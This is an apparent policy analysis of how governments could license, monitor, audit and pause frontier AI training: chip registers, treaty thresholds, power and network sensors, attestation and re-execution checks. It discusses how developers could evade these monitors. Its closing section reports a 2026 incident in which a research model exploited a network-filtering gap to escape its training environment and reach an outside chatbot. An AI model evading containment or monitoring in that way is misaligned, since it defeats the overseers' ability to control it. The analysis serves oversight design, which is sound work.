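A regulator can't tell whether a developer has declared all its runs without knowing what chips the developer has. MIRI's draft would require each country to register every "covered chip cluster", which means any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. The chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together.

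Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit and could stay in an ordinary office. A third in the same building would bring all three under the treaty. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips exceeds the limit. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes covers some clusters that the speed limit misses. Five of the chips in Lux, the Oak Ridge machine, are only as fast as about 12 or 13 H100s, but together they have 1,440 gigabytes of memory. The drafters added the memory limit to make it harder to split an illegal run among many small clusters.

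They chose 16 partly by working out how long an unmonitored cluster would take to train something significant. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If Anyone Builds It assumes 50 percent utilization, which its commentary calls realistic but optimistic, so 16 chips would manage:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

A cluster at the threshold of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. People could therefore do some training that ought to be monitored unnoticed, but a banned run from scratch would be impractically slow. The drafters also considered cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the threshold by accident. The drafters considered a lower threshold, perhaps eight, but small clusters are hard to find, and they expect finding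 even clusters of 16 to be a challenge.

The legal limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, is less reassuring. The same 16 chips would reach it in about 73 days, so someone with half a million dollars of hardware could download a strong open model and train it past the limit in under three months. Chips that run 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed would halve all these times if the developer could train at that precision. The commentary allows for lowering the limit later.

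Countries would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each country would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so a country couldn't report working chips as broken and keep using them.

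The training ban would apply from the start, but waiting 120 days for a complete inventory would give the largest site today enough time to do the ninety-day Colossus run about ten times. The commentary mentions a staged alternative in which countries would declare and centralize data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. The drafters worry that this would give states more opportunity to hide smaller clusters. Measuring the largest machines first still seems worth that risk, since those are the ones that could break the ban within weeks.

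Taking inventory of chips already in a state facility requires little extra work. The host sees each delivery, can count the racks at any time, and can trace the cables to see which halls could be used together for pretraining. A regulator visiting a private site would need the owner's purchase records and regular recounts to learn as much. But the host has no extra information about chips elsewhere, so it would still have to ask the developer what other computing the developer owned or rented.

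### Declaring the run and deciding on it

Under MIRI's draft, a country would report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it began, including runs by private companies. The declaration would contain all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body could ask for anything else they thought relevant and could refuse the run if the developer didn't give them enough access.

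Frontier developers regard much of this as their most valuable property, and the data may include medical or banking records. The draft therefore lets staff read the material under supervision, either at the facility or through an approved secure system, with a log of what they opened. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away.

Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, in person at the facility. Either side could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. This is unusual for a license, but the drafters feared that better algorithms could make small runs dangerous. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, including some runs above the size normally banned.

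A host would already know some of what is in a declaration, such as who had booked the chips, how many, and for how long. The developer would have to tell it the size of the model, what was in the data, why it wanted to train the model, and whether the run started from scratch or from an existing model, which changes the limit by a factor of ten in MIRI's scheme. The host would need monitoring and auditing to check whether these answers are true.

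Hosting matters more when a regulator refuses a run. A regulator who turns down a run at a private data center has to trust the company to obey, or watch the site and go to court if it doesn't. A state that hosts the run can decline to allocate the chips. It has this advantage where it runs the machine, as it does through a contractor at a national laboratory. If the company has its own chips in a leased building, it has access to them whether or not the run is approved.

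The same power makes delay wasteful. Waiting even a week for an inspector's signature would leave 200,000 chips idle, and developers would press for automatic approval of routine runs. MIRI's draft has a modest version of this. At the start, the technical body would approve a list of small changes that the developer could make during training and would only have to report when it made them. Without such a list, engineers would need permission every time they adjusted a failing run.

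### Supervising the run and releasing the model

During training, the technical body could monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. If a checkpoint showed worrying abilities or behavior, the body could order a pause in that run, or in every run of the same kind, until it judged that training could safely continue.

A host could see for itself that a sixty-day run was still going on day seventy, or that the developer had started using a second hall. But someone would have to test the checkpoints to learn that the model had become good at breaking into computers, since the electricity meter wouldn't show it. The developer's engineers know best which tests the model is likely to pass easily and what it did unexpectedly last week. As in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the license could require a report each time compute increases by a set amount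 and let the regulator run its own tests on the same checkpoints.

The draft is less detailed about what happens when training ends. The technical body could demand the final model, but the article on training does not require separate permission to release it. A regime that licensed frontier runs would need that requirement, because tests on the finished model may reveal things that no one could have known when approving the run. The regulator might then bar the developer from publishing the weights, or allow a small group of customers to use the model before everyone else.

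A host could physically enforce such a decision only until the weights left its data center, which could happen quickly. The weights of a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit form take up about two terabytes, which a 25-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about eleven minutes. The state would need to control outgoing connections from the first day of training, because checkpoints saved before training ends are valuable too. If it let the model serve customers from the same building, it would also have to ask the developer who those customers were and what they could do with the model. Once an authorized copy moved to a private data center, the host would have no more control over that copy than any other regulator.

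### Executive Order 14141

The United States briefly adopted a policy that used federal land as a reason to impose duties on AI developers. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The goal was to have the data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies would pay for the facilities and could own them.

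*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) tied these sites to both security and model evaluation. Applicants were to submit a plan for the frontier training they proposed to do, along with security measures that included rules on who could enter. The leases would then require them to meet standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and the order specifically required them to protect model weights.

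The owner or operator of each frontier data center would also sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department, acting through its AI Safety Institute. The memorandum was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of risks from models developed, modified, run or stored at the site. It would have covered even models that a company trained elsewhere and only ran on federal land. Operators would cooperate with recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security, and report who had invested in the facilities and the models.

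The order offered an early declaration and a right to some cooperation on testing, but this still fell well short of a license. Developers submitted the training plan with their application, perhaps two years before the machines were running, and their plans change a lot in that time. No lease term let an official refuse a particular run or block a release after a bad test result. The departments also had to impose the terms only as far as they judged them consistent with their legal powers and the national interest.

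According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of notes to the US Code, the security standards under Executive Order 14141 were supposed to draw on guidelines written under Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, six days after the new order. Trump then revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23, 2025. His replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land to data centers but doesn't require anyone to evaluate models or protect weights. Its stated policy is to ease regulatory burdens, and projects can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or by committing $500 million.

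The land program continued without those duties. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. For the Tennessee site, the department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) required companies to be American-owned, disclose their foreign connections, and report any change within fifteen business days for as long as the lease lasted. The department could end the lease over a serious foreign-influence risk. The request's rules on eligibility and land use contain no equivalent provision for a risk from the model.

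This arrangement probably wouldn't amount to hosting. One of the two Oak Ridge areas lies outside the laboratory's fence and has no security restrictions of its own. The tenant would build and operate everything and buy its electricity from the utility. The department would keep the right to enter without notice in an emergency, but it would have no power switch and no staff in the machine hall.

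At Paducah in Kentucky, the department has chosen the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt data center, and another company will own the power plant. Brookfield was still talking to possible users in July 2026, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), so no one could yet say which models would train there. In South Carolina, the engineering contractor Amentum has won only the right to negotiate a lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. In Tennessee, the department was not accepting the proposals it had asked for, Pounds reported in August 2026 in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

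A lease could still include a licensing requirement. The Oak Ridge request has a clause limiting tenants to uses that the government expressly permits, and a future administration could use that clause to require approval for training runs above a certain size. A signed lease would probably also survive a change of president better than an executive order, since the tenant and the government would both have to agree to amend it. But a company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, so the companies most worth supervising would accept serious restrictions only if federal sites were much cheaper or quicker to develop.

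### Laws that need no hosting

Other governments have placed duties on the developer directly. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are comparable.

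For declarations, the act reaches further than a hosting rule, because it covers models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, while a hosting rule covers only training in the host's own buildings. But the act doesn't require developers to get permission before they start a run, and the Commission has no one at the data center to notice an undeclared one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It too requires reporting but no license. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is less demanding. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)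 describes a voluntary agreement under which the companies are to have internal controls and an external auditor.

A government could get most of the information in a declaration through laws like the European one, and could add a licensing requirement to them without owning any data centers. Executive Order 14141 shows that a government can also offer land for data centers without imposing such duties, since federal land stayed available after the order's duties ended. The strongest combination would be a statute requiring a license for every large run, wherever it took place, and state hosting to enforce the license conditions for the most dangerous runs.

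### What a FLOP threshold misses

Any of these rules can be accurate about pretraining and still miss much of the work that makes a model capable, most clearly in reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training but leaves some room for argument about which operations belong to the run. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, compared with the usual six for training. If a developer discarded nine out of ten attempts and trained on the rest, it would use 20 operations to generate attempts for every 6 it used on updates. Classing the generation as inference would leave out about three-quarters of the compute.

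The draft's definitions and its article on training also don't settle whether compute is added up across several rounds of training on the same model. If it isn't, a developer could do a long series of runs just below 10²² FLOP without reporting any of them. A careful regulator would write a cumulative total into the license.

Compute is harder to count in distillation, where a developer has a stronger model answer a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a smaller model with 100 billion parameters is trained on them. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them takes about 6 × 10²³. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller model would be legal only if the compute used to generate the tokens didn't count. The smaller model would also benefit from all the compute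 used to develop the stronger model, which neither figure includes.

The EU AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled copies of frontier models if they cost more than $5 million to make. Both approaches depend on knowing where the training data came from, which developers can easily leave out of a declaration.

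A host could avoid some of these arguments by licensing chip-hours instead of training FLOP. It would give the developer a fixed number of chip-hours for the whole project, and experiments, discarded attempts and synthetic data would all count against that number. The measure would be crude and would work only if services for customers ran in a separate hall with its own allowance. But the host could check the total from its own records without deciding which operations were training.

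The host wouldn't see work done elsewhere. A developer could generate its model's attempts at training tasks in a private data center and bring in the results, or buy a stronger model's answers from a company in another country. A trillion tokens take up only a few terabytes and look like any other text. The host could require developers to disclose the origin of all training data as a condition of the license, and inspectors could compare samples with the output of known models, but these checks would probably catch careless copying more often than deliberate evasion.

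## Monitoring and auditing what the chips do

A license can limit a training run and a declaration can describe it, but someone still has to check what the chips compute. An inspector can learn almost nothing about this by walking through the machine hall, because the same racks could be pretraining a frontier model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

Inspectors could use checks ranging from counting the chips to rerunning part of the developer's work. The simple checks work today but reveal little about the computation. More demanding checks could reveal a great deal, but researchers have so far tested them mainly on small models and single machines.

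### Shavit's training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a four-step scheme that many later designs build on. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The scheme is for inspectors dealing with a developer that would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them.

1. At random moments, the built-in software on each AI chip pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The chip stores only a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the copy.
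2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every model, with the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching weights and the transcript that led to them. Inspectors test the transcript by redoing parts of the training, then check whether the run it describes was legal.

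The last step works only if a developer can't invent a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit thinks inventing one would plausibly be very hard, because the data and settings almost completely determine the weights, but doesn't prove it.

Large runs are easier to catch by random inspection. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the owner of 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that. Only snapshots from the second half of the run would prove a violation. If that half took a year, it would occupy about 4,000 chips at full speed, or 4 percent of the owner's stock. If each chip saved a snapshot about every ten days, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. With a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chance would require inspecting 770 chips a year.

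Shavit estimates that enforcing that lower limit across ten million chips worldwide would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit presents all this as a design with unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. There was also no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to stay outside the snapshot system.

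### Three later designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the possible checks into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Each layer should be able to verify an agreement largely by itself, so a failure in one wouldn't ruin the whole system. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start soonest.

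*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can split training among small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One version of their scheme needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified and trust to run confidential tests.

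*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, points out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, a chip that reports its own location needs a secret key that no government can extract, which current chips probably can't guarantee. An inspector with a list of serial numbers and a camera can already check where the chips are. This is the argument most favorable to hosting, because a host has this kind of access all year.

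| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open | Readiness in 2026 | Physical control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals, cameras and resident inspectors | Which chips are present and whether they move | What the chips compute | Ready | Regular or permanent access |
| Site electricity meter | Roughly how much computing the site could be doing | The purpose of the computing | Ready | Access to the meter or grid data |
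| Current sensors on chips | Whether activity resembles training or departs from declared work | Which model, and why it is running | Tests on single chips | Yes |
| Network limits and taps | Whether chips can easily train together, and what data leaves | Work that needs little communication | Limits need small changes; taps need development | Yes |
| On-chip attestation | Which code and data a chip used | Whether someone has broken the chip's security | Early commercial versions, doubtful against a state | Little in principle, sample inspections in practice |
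| Re-execution | Whether declared work really happened | Undeclared work | Works on small models | A trusted cluster, preferably on site |

### Counting chips and watching the building

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, seal the servers so that any opening leaves a mark, and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that such visits could begin almost immediately. The visits are mainly meant to ensure that the chips a country has declared aren't moved elsewhere.

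Private owners may not want inspectors in their data centers. Shavit suggests sending randomly chosen servers to a neutral site for inspection instead, after the owner removes any sensitive storage. A state host with staff on site wouldn't need to send servers away, and could notice a missing one the same day.

Neither method reveals what the chips are computing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would probably need chips that log their activity.

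Inspectors who stay in the building can also get to know the staff, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings, so that an employer can't cut its staff off from the inspectors. Financial rewards may also help. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds received a total of $83 million. Such programs would probably work less well when the state itself is cheating, since it can classify the project and prosecute anyone who talks.

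### Measuring electricity

Inspectors can use a power meter to estimate roughly how much computing a site is doing. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so a similar site drawing 100 megawatts would have a peak of about 6.7 × 10¹⁹. In thirty days at 30 to 50 percent utilization, the site would perform between 5 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range would be wider if inspectors didn't know the type of chip or the precision of the arithmetic.

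At a big site, a small percentage error in measuring total compute can be as large as a whole training run. Five percent of the ninety-day run on Colossus is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore think external measurements best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute.

Inspectors also can't tell from the site's power meter whether the chips are training a model, but they might be able to with sensors on individual chips. In each training step, a chip runs the model forward to make predictions, works backward to calculate corrections, and then updates the weights. The update depends mostly on memory speed, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference only runs the model forward, with no backward pass or weight update.

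*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three sets of experiments have since begun to provide them.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspector who distrusts the operator would need tamper-proof counters.

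Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The operator's software can't change what such a probe measures. They used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and other computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models their classifier hadn't seen. Detection stayed high against most of the disguises they tried, and an extra test raised the weakest result to at least 98 percent. Someone would have to install and protect these probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

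Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and flagged any later activity that looked different, rather than teaching a program to recognize training. In the main test, the monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That would still be far too many false alarms for a large site, since 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour at the same rate. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could also wait to act until thousands of connected chips raised alarms together, as they might in a frontier run. But researchers would have to test this on a real cluster, because Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters.

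The method also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor signaled an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. When they were corrupt, it could miss training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor on a known training job exposes some of these faults, but not all. A host that operated the machine could make the recordings before a developer had access to it.

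### Watching the network

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a practical way to hinder pretraining is to divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups.

If one group generates 100,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes once software packages it for sending, the group would need a connection of about 160 megabits per second. Sending a full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, about two terabytes, would take more than a day over that connection. Ordinary pretraining needs an exchange like that after every batch.

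Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Someone would have to make sure that nobody added cables to get around it.

Recording the traffic could show more than limiting it. Baker and colleagues want taps that log a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. To tap every link, chip makers would have to redesign equipment right next to the chips. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to add but would capture less. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors would also need the keys.

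*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway between a data center and the outside world that would hash everything entering or leaving. The operator would store the data and give inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

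The gateway is meant to make it very hard to get a forbidden job's results out without leaving a record, but it wouldn't stop the job from running. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Their design assumes that someone is physically monitoring the site to rule out a second, hidden connection. A host could do this monitoring more easily than a visiting inspector.

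### On-chip attestation

On chips that support it, secure boot allows only approved system software to start. That software can then log the chip's work and sign the logs with a secret key stored in the chip. The signed logs could confirm that certain code and data produced a certain model. Inspectors would learn much more from them than from power or network measurements, and might not have to visit the site.

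Several chip makers already offer some of these features. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But a hostile government would be a much more capable opponent than the participants in that trial. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

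A tamper-resistant counter that records how many operations the chip performs would be especially useful for enforcing a FLOP limit. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner. Ansari says secure counters still need research and development, and cites one estimate that this would take eighteen months to four years, followed by another four years before enough chips have them.

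A separate security processor next to each chip might be ready sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

Whether chips sit in a private building or a state facility matters for attestation because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage, so inspectors would still want to examine a random sample of chips. Guards and cameras would also give an attacker less opportunity to tamper with the chips.

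### Running the work again

Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run by re-executing parts of it. The developer first hands over hashes of its checkpoints and of its training data in the order it was used. Inspectors then choose random segments of the run, load the checkpoint from the start of each segment, rerun the training on the recorded data, and see whether they reach the next checkpoint.

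Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Another reason to use short segments, according to *SciCheck* (2026), is that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights. Repeating a few steps from a fixed starting point should give almost the same result every time.

Small differences remain because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different hardware can give different results for the same computation, and that these differences can build up over a run. Inspectors must therefore decide how large a difference to accept. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which covers multi-stage AI workflows, the parties fix both the measure of difference and the limit in advance.

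*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model trained with every operation in a definite order, so anyone can replay a training step on other hardware and get exactly the same bits. One machine couldn't replay the whole run, but many auditors could each check some of the steps. The training data and every intermediate checkpoint are public.

This is probably the closest thing yet to a working prototype of re-execution. But a frontier developer would be much less willing to publish its data, and *Hawkeye* notes that forcing hardware to give repeatable results often slows it down significantly. A cryptographic proof could in principle confirm the training without re-running it, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too computationally demanding for routine use on large models.

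#### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, chosen at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so all n are honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment of a training run, inspectors need to check 59 segments if 5 percent are false and 299 if 1 percent are false. These numbers barely depend on the length of the run. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to network records. If one record in a thousand is misreported, 3,200 checks would give a 96 percent chance of detecting the misreporting.

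A ninety-day training run contains 12,960 ten-minute segments. Re-running 299 of them would take about fifty hours on a cluster as fast as the original, or almost seven months on one a hundredth as fast. Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for the checks, but the developer would have to save more checkpoints. Even saving one every ten minutes would require about 26 petabytes of storage for the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

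The formula assumes that the developer commits to its records before inspectors choose which segments to check, and that it can't predict their choices. If it knew the choices in advance, it could record those segments accurately and falsify others.

The calculation also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs catch only half of the false segments, inspectors need to test 119 segments instead of 59 when 5 percent are false. Rounding differences can also make honest segments fail. If 1 percent of them do, an honest developer has a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 tested segments. Inspectors would have to investigate each failure, or accept a few and miss some cheating.

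The checks would also usually miss very rare violations. If only one of the 12,960 segments were false, checking 299 would find it about 2 percent of the time.

The biggest gap is work that the developer leaves out of its records, since inspectors can re-run only what they know about. To find unrecorded work, they need to account for all the chips' time. The developer from the previous section who reserved 2,000 H100s for sixty days had 2.88 million chip-hours. If inspectors verified 2.8 million of them, the remaining 80,000 would still be enough for about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, slightly above MIRI's proposed limit for further training of an existing model.

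Inspectors also need to know how long the declared work should have taken, because an unusually slow job might leave time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating that duration as an open problem. A host could compare the job with similar ones run on the same machines.

### Telling training from inference

Reinforcement learning is difficult for all of these methods because it consists largely of generating outputs. A chip producing a model's attempts at a task does the same kind of computing as a chip serving customers.

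In the earlier example of a developer who discards nine out of ten attempts, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations. If separate chips handle generation and weight updates at similar efficiency, about three-quarters of the chips run only inference. A perfect sensor would correctly show that these chips weren't updating a model, but inspectors would still need to know what the outputs were for.

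The 2026 experiments don't settle how well sensors would work here. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples) and compared them with inference. Their recordings support claims about those activities, but not about a cluster where training and generation are parts of the same process.

Chips that can run models but not train them wouldn't solve the problem either. MIRI suggests building them as a way to verify that a data center isn't doing large-scale training. But they could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning uses as training data, as long as other chips updated the weights.

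Network records might help more. A hall that serves customers sends its outputs to them and usually keeps the same model for some time. In reinforcement learning, the outputs go to a scoring program and new weights keep coming back. Inspectors could look for these patterns, though legitimate updates to customer models would also bring in new weights.

A host might also compare the amount of text a hall generated with the amount customers received. The two numbers would rarely match, even at an honest company, because models often write long passages of reasoning that customers never see, and companies use the same chips for safety tests and experiments. Inspectors could use the comparison to decide where to ask questions, but it couldn't prove a violation by itself.

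Inspectors could get much better evidence from the chips' inputs and outputs than from their electricity use. Ten thousand scored attempts at one programming problem would probably be reinforcement learning, while the same number of different customer questions would probably come from an ordinary service. Inspectors could also regenerate some of the declared outputs to confirm that the stated model produced them. However, they might have to read private conversations or see valuable training tasks.

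*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pretraining but says that future agreements may have to cover inference and later stages of training. A regime set up today would probably need to cover them from the start.

### What hosting adds

Hosting helps most with installing sensors and wiring. A state that builds a data center can install current probes and network taps before the servers arrive. It can also put a trusted cluster in the same building so that model weights can be tested without leaving the site. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements in existing data centers may require a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

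Permanent access also lets inspectors respond faster to an alarm. If a sensor reports unexpected training at a private site, the evidence may be gone before inspectors get inside. At a state-hosted site, resident staff could look at the machine within minutes and ask the engineers what was running.

A state that operates the computers may also be able to use cheaper methods. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between customers who rent chips and companies that run their own. A customer normally has no control over the host's telemetry, so a state operator could rely on the built-in readings without waiting for tamper-proof counters. A company running its own chips on government land could still alter those readings, and foreign inspectors would worry that the state could do the same.

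A regulator could get many of these benefits by requiring new private data centers to include the same equipment and admit resident inspectors. If the inspectors could enter without restriction, the building's ownership would make little difference to most measurements. State hosting has a larger advantage where a company could delay access, or where installing the sensors would require taking an existing cluster offline.

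None of this equipment would help inspectors understand a new algorithm. A developer might find a method that produces a much more capable model with the same number of operations. Neither the power readings nor the FLOP total would change, so inspectors would need to examine the code.

They would still have to evaluate the finished model. A host can ensure that the model being tested is the one the training run produced, which would prevent a developer from submitting a weaker substitute. But this is useful only if the tests can find dangerous abilities, and MIRI warns that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

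Hosting could make it harder to protect trade secrets, because government staff would be near the machines all the time. The sensors are also a risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure of neural networks and some of their weights. A developer would want limits on how much detail the sensors record and who can keep the recordings.

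Some of the designs offer partial protection. Hashes let inspectors check records without taking a copy of the data, and a confidential test can return only a pass or fail. Both sides could also examine the monitoring devices before anyone installs them. These protections would also work at a private site, and some companies would trust them more there.

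## Pausing training and proving that it has stopped

When monitoring reveals an undeclared run, or a model that has broken out of its test environment, someone has to stop the work and then convince others that it has stopped. A "pause" can mean at least four things, which vary greatly in cost and in how easily an outsider can check them. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large site.

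| Act | Authority needed | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one run | Control of the job, or a license condition that binds whoever has it | Minutes | Logs, plus evidence of what the freed chips do next |
| Stopping all training while inference continues | Power over all of a developer's training | Hours to end the jobs, days or weeks to settle unclear cases | Workload verification for as long as the pause lasts |
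| Powering down a site | Control of the grid connection, generators and batteries | Seconds in an emergency, hours for an orderly shutdown | Electricity readings, sealed breakers, cameras |
| Barring a restart elsewhere | Law or treaty covering every place with enough chips | Weeks or months | No direct proof, only searches that find nothing |

### Stopping training but not the chips

To stop a single run, an engineer tells the scheduling software to end the job. The chips usually save a last checkpoint first, which the developer can reload later to carry on from the same point. The checkpoint has to include the records the training algorithm updates as it runs, as well as the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, it takes up about 14 terabytes in a common setup, compared with two for the weights alone. If the engineer kills the job without saving, the developer loses only the work since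 the previous checkpoint.

A log entry can show that a training job ended, but the developer could have restarted it under another name. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips did afterwards.

Companies can be slow to stop a training run even when they want to. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

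OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard a month earlier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If that rule applied on September 20, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach. A delay of two and a half hours can matter a great deal under a low compute limit. In that time, a run on the whole of Colossus at 40 percent utilization would use about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times MIRI's proposed limit for further training of an existing model.

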